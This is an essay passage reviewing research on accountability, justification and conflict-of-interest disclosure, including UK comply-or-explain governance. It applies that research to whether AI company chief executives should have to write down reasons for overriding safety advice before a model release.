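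In a 1983 experiment, Tetlock tested whether it matters when people learn that they will have to justify a decision. Participants read the evidence from a murder case. Those who did not have to justify their verdict gave too much weight to whatever they read first. Those who knew from the start that they would have to justify it largely avoided this mistake. Those who learned this only after reading the evidence made the same mistake as the first group, presumably because they had already formed an impression.

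Having to justify a choice tends to make people look for arguments in its favor if they have already committed to it in front of others. Woodcock had leaned toward approving eteplirsen for about two years before she wrote her memo, so based on this research one would expect the memo to defend her position rather than reexamine it. An AI executive who has promised investors a June 1 launch is likewise partly committed when the safety advice arrives on May 18, even though she has not formally decided. A duty to write reasons would probably do more good if it began when the company set the launch date, for example by requiring her to state then what test results would lead her to delay.

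Having to justify a decision creates a different problem when the audience's preferences are known. *Do the Right Thing* reports an experiment in which staff from several advertising agencies took part in a simulated meeting about an advertisement. Having to justify themselves could lead them to emphasize whatever was acceptable to the people they felt answerable to, rather than the most accurate information. Because the participants were experienced professionals doing a version of their normal work, the result is more relevant to executives than most studies of students.

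The third condition, a focus on how people decide, is harder to apply. *Process Versus Outcome Accountability* reviews experiments that favor judging people on their process, but points out blind spots in this research. One obvious risk is that people learn to produce a good record without deciding more carefully. An executive could meet with her safety team, list its concerns and answer each in a paragraph without seriously considering a delay. But judging her only on the result would be worse when the feared harm is rare, because, as with the shuttle, even a reckless decision will usually turn out fine.

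Most laboratory studies also involve strangers who have little at stake and will never meet again. These studies are useful for finding out which details of accountability matter, but they can't show how large the effects would be on a chief executive.

### When disclosure backfires

Experiments on a related kind of disclosure suggest that recording an override and sending it to the board can make an executive less careful and the directors less skeptical. In principle it should do the opposite, because she is disclosing something unfavorable to her case.

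Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, studied advisers with a conflict of interest. Participants estimated the value of a jar of coins with help from an adviser who had seen it more closely. Some advisers earned more when the participant's estimate was accurate, and others when it was high. Some of the conflicted advisers had to disclose how they were paid. Disclosure led these advisers to exaggerate more, and participants still did not discount their advice enough. Disclosure could therefore leave the people it was supposed to protect worse off.

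The researchers proposed two explanations and tested them in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (2011). One is strategic exaggeration, in which an adviser who expects others to discount her advice may exaggerate to compensate. The other is moral licensing, the feeling that having warned someone makes it more acceptable to mislead them.

Disclosure can also put pressure on the person who receives it. Experiments by Sunita Sah and colleagues found that people may trust an adviser less after learning of a conflict of interest but feel more obliged to follow the advice, partly because refusing would look like an accusation. A director could feel similar pressure if the chief executive tells the board that the safety team objected and that she considers the risk acceptable, because voting to delay the release would mean openly questioning her judgment.

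Later research has not settled how general these effects are. Cain and Banker (2020) report in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?* that some experiments suggest feedback, penalties and professional norms reduce the harm. They argue that many of these experiments are unrealistic because they make it obvious that the adviser is deliberately lying. Cain was defending a conclusion he had helped to establish, but the objection is reasonable, because bias is much harder to detect in someone who honestly believes in a launch than in someone who is lying.

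Reputation may not be enough to fix the problem either. In *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, Deck and Tracy ran another experiment with jars of coins, in which advisers had reputations to protect. They concluded that mandatory disclosure can make matters worse and may be unnecessary where advisers compete for clients.

All of these experiments concern disclosing a motive, whereas an override record discloses a disagreement, which is probably more useful to the person reading it. A client who learns that an adviser earns a commission still does not know how much to adjust the advice, but a director who reads that the filters fail too often and need six weeks of work can ask about those specific problems. The safety team's memo also gives directors a second opinion, which clients rarely seek on their own. Directors lose these advantages if the chief executive summarizes the objection in her own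 words and they never see the original.

### Companies that can comply or explain

British company law offers a large real-world example of written reasons for departing from advice. The UK's corporate governance code recommends, among other things, that a listed company have independent directors and not let the same person be both chair and chief executive. A company may ignore a recommendation if it explains why in its annual report. Shareholders, rather than a regulator, are supposed to judge whether the explanation is good enough.

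*Corporate governance in the UK* (Arcot, Bruno and Faure-Grimaud, 2010) examined 245 non-financial companies from 1998 to 2004. Compliance with the governance code rose over the period, but the paper also found problems with monitoring and enforcement, and companies that departed from the code often gave standard explanations. A company can satisfy the duty to explain with a stock sentence from which shareholders learn nothing about the company, much as a pharmacist learns little about a patient from "will monitor".

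The Financial Reporting Council (FRC), which maintains the code, later gave a more favorable account, stating that a large majority of companies that departed from the code fully explained their reasons (FRC, 2012). The two accounts cover different years, and a regulator may accept an explanation that a researcher would call boilerplate. The FRC also had an interest in showing that its system worked.

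The rise in compliance doesn't establish that having to explain changes decisions, because investors were also pressing companies to follow the code and there was no comparison group that could ignore it without explaining. Since complying required no explanation, some companies may have adopted arrangements that did not suit them. Executives at an AI company might likewise follow poorly supported safety advice because it is easier than writing a rebuttal. When the feared harm is severe, that is a less serious mistake than overriding sound advice.

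The code shows that explanations can fill up with stock phrases when nobody in particular has to read them. A small shareholder gains little from studying one company's reasons closely, and large investors own shares in hundreds of companies. An override record would be less likely to have this problem if it were sent to a named director who had to reply than if it were published for everyone.

### What carries over to a model release

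A chief executive deciding on a release is more like the antibiotic prescriber than the clinician who receives 1,000 drug alerts a year. Major releases are rare, so a request for reasons would not get lost among many similar ones. An hour spent writing a page is also very little compared with the months that go into a model. Override records are therefore more likely to become meaningless paperwork at companies that require one for every small disagreement than at those that limit them to serious advice.

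But the doctors had little to gain from an unnecessary prescription beyond a satisfied patient and a shorter visit, so a little embarrassment could be enough to deter them. A release may be worth billions of dollars to a company, and in the earlier expected-cost example, even a large increase in personal blame did not stop a launch with a small chance of disaster. None of the experiments here tests whether having to write down a reason can deter someone with so much to gain.

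Medical guidelines also gave the doctors a fairly clear right answer. Few of their colleagues would defend antibiotics for a cold, so the doctors had difficulty writing a respectable reason for prescribing them. A chief executive can often find a respectable reason to release a model, because experts disagree about the danger and the evidence is thin. If she is advised to delay the release by six weeks, she can argue that the engineers will improve the filters after launch, and she may sincerely believe it.

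A leader who overrides a safety recommendation can also always cite competition. If a rival is about to launch a similar model, she can write that waiting would lose the company its lead without making the public safer. This may sometimes be true, but it could easily become the AI industry's version of "patient tolerated before". A reader could test the claim by asking for details, such as which competing model has the same dangerous ability and how much the delay would really hurt the company.

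The audience may be the most important difference. A doctor can't be sure who will open a patient's record, and a colleague who does has no stake in the prescription. The chief executive knows her directors, may have helped choose them, and knows that many want the company to succeed commercially. The laboratory research suggests she will write what they find acceptable. A reader whose reaction she can't predict, such as an outside evaluator or a regulator with technical staff, should have more effect on her thinking, provided she knows before deciding that this reader will see her reasons.

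Major releases produce too few safety recommendations for a trial to settle these questions. Suppose executives currently reject 20 percent of recommendations and a written record would cut that to 10 percent. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference, a trial would need about 200 recommendations with the record and 200 without it. A company that ships many minor updates could run a smaller version by randomly choosing which safety objections require a written answer from the manager in charge, then comparing how often managers delay or change the update. It would also have to count the objections, in case staff raised fewer once they knew managers would have to reply.
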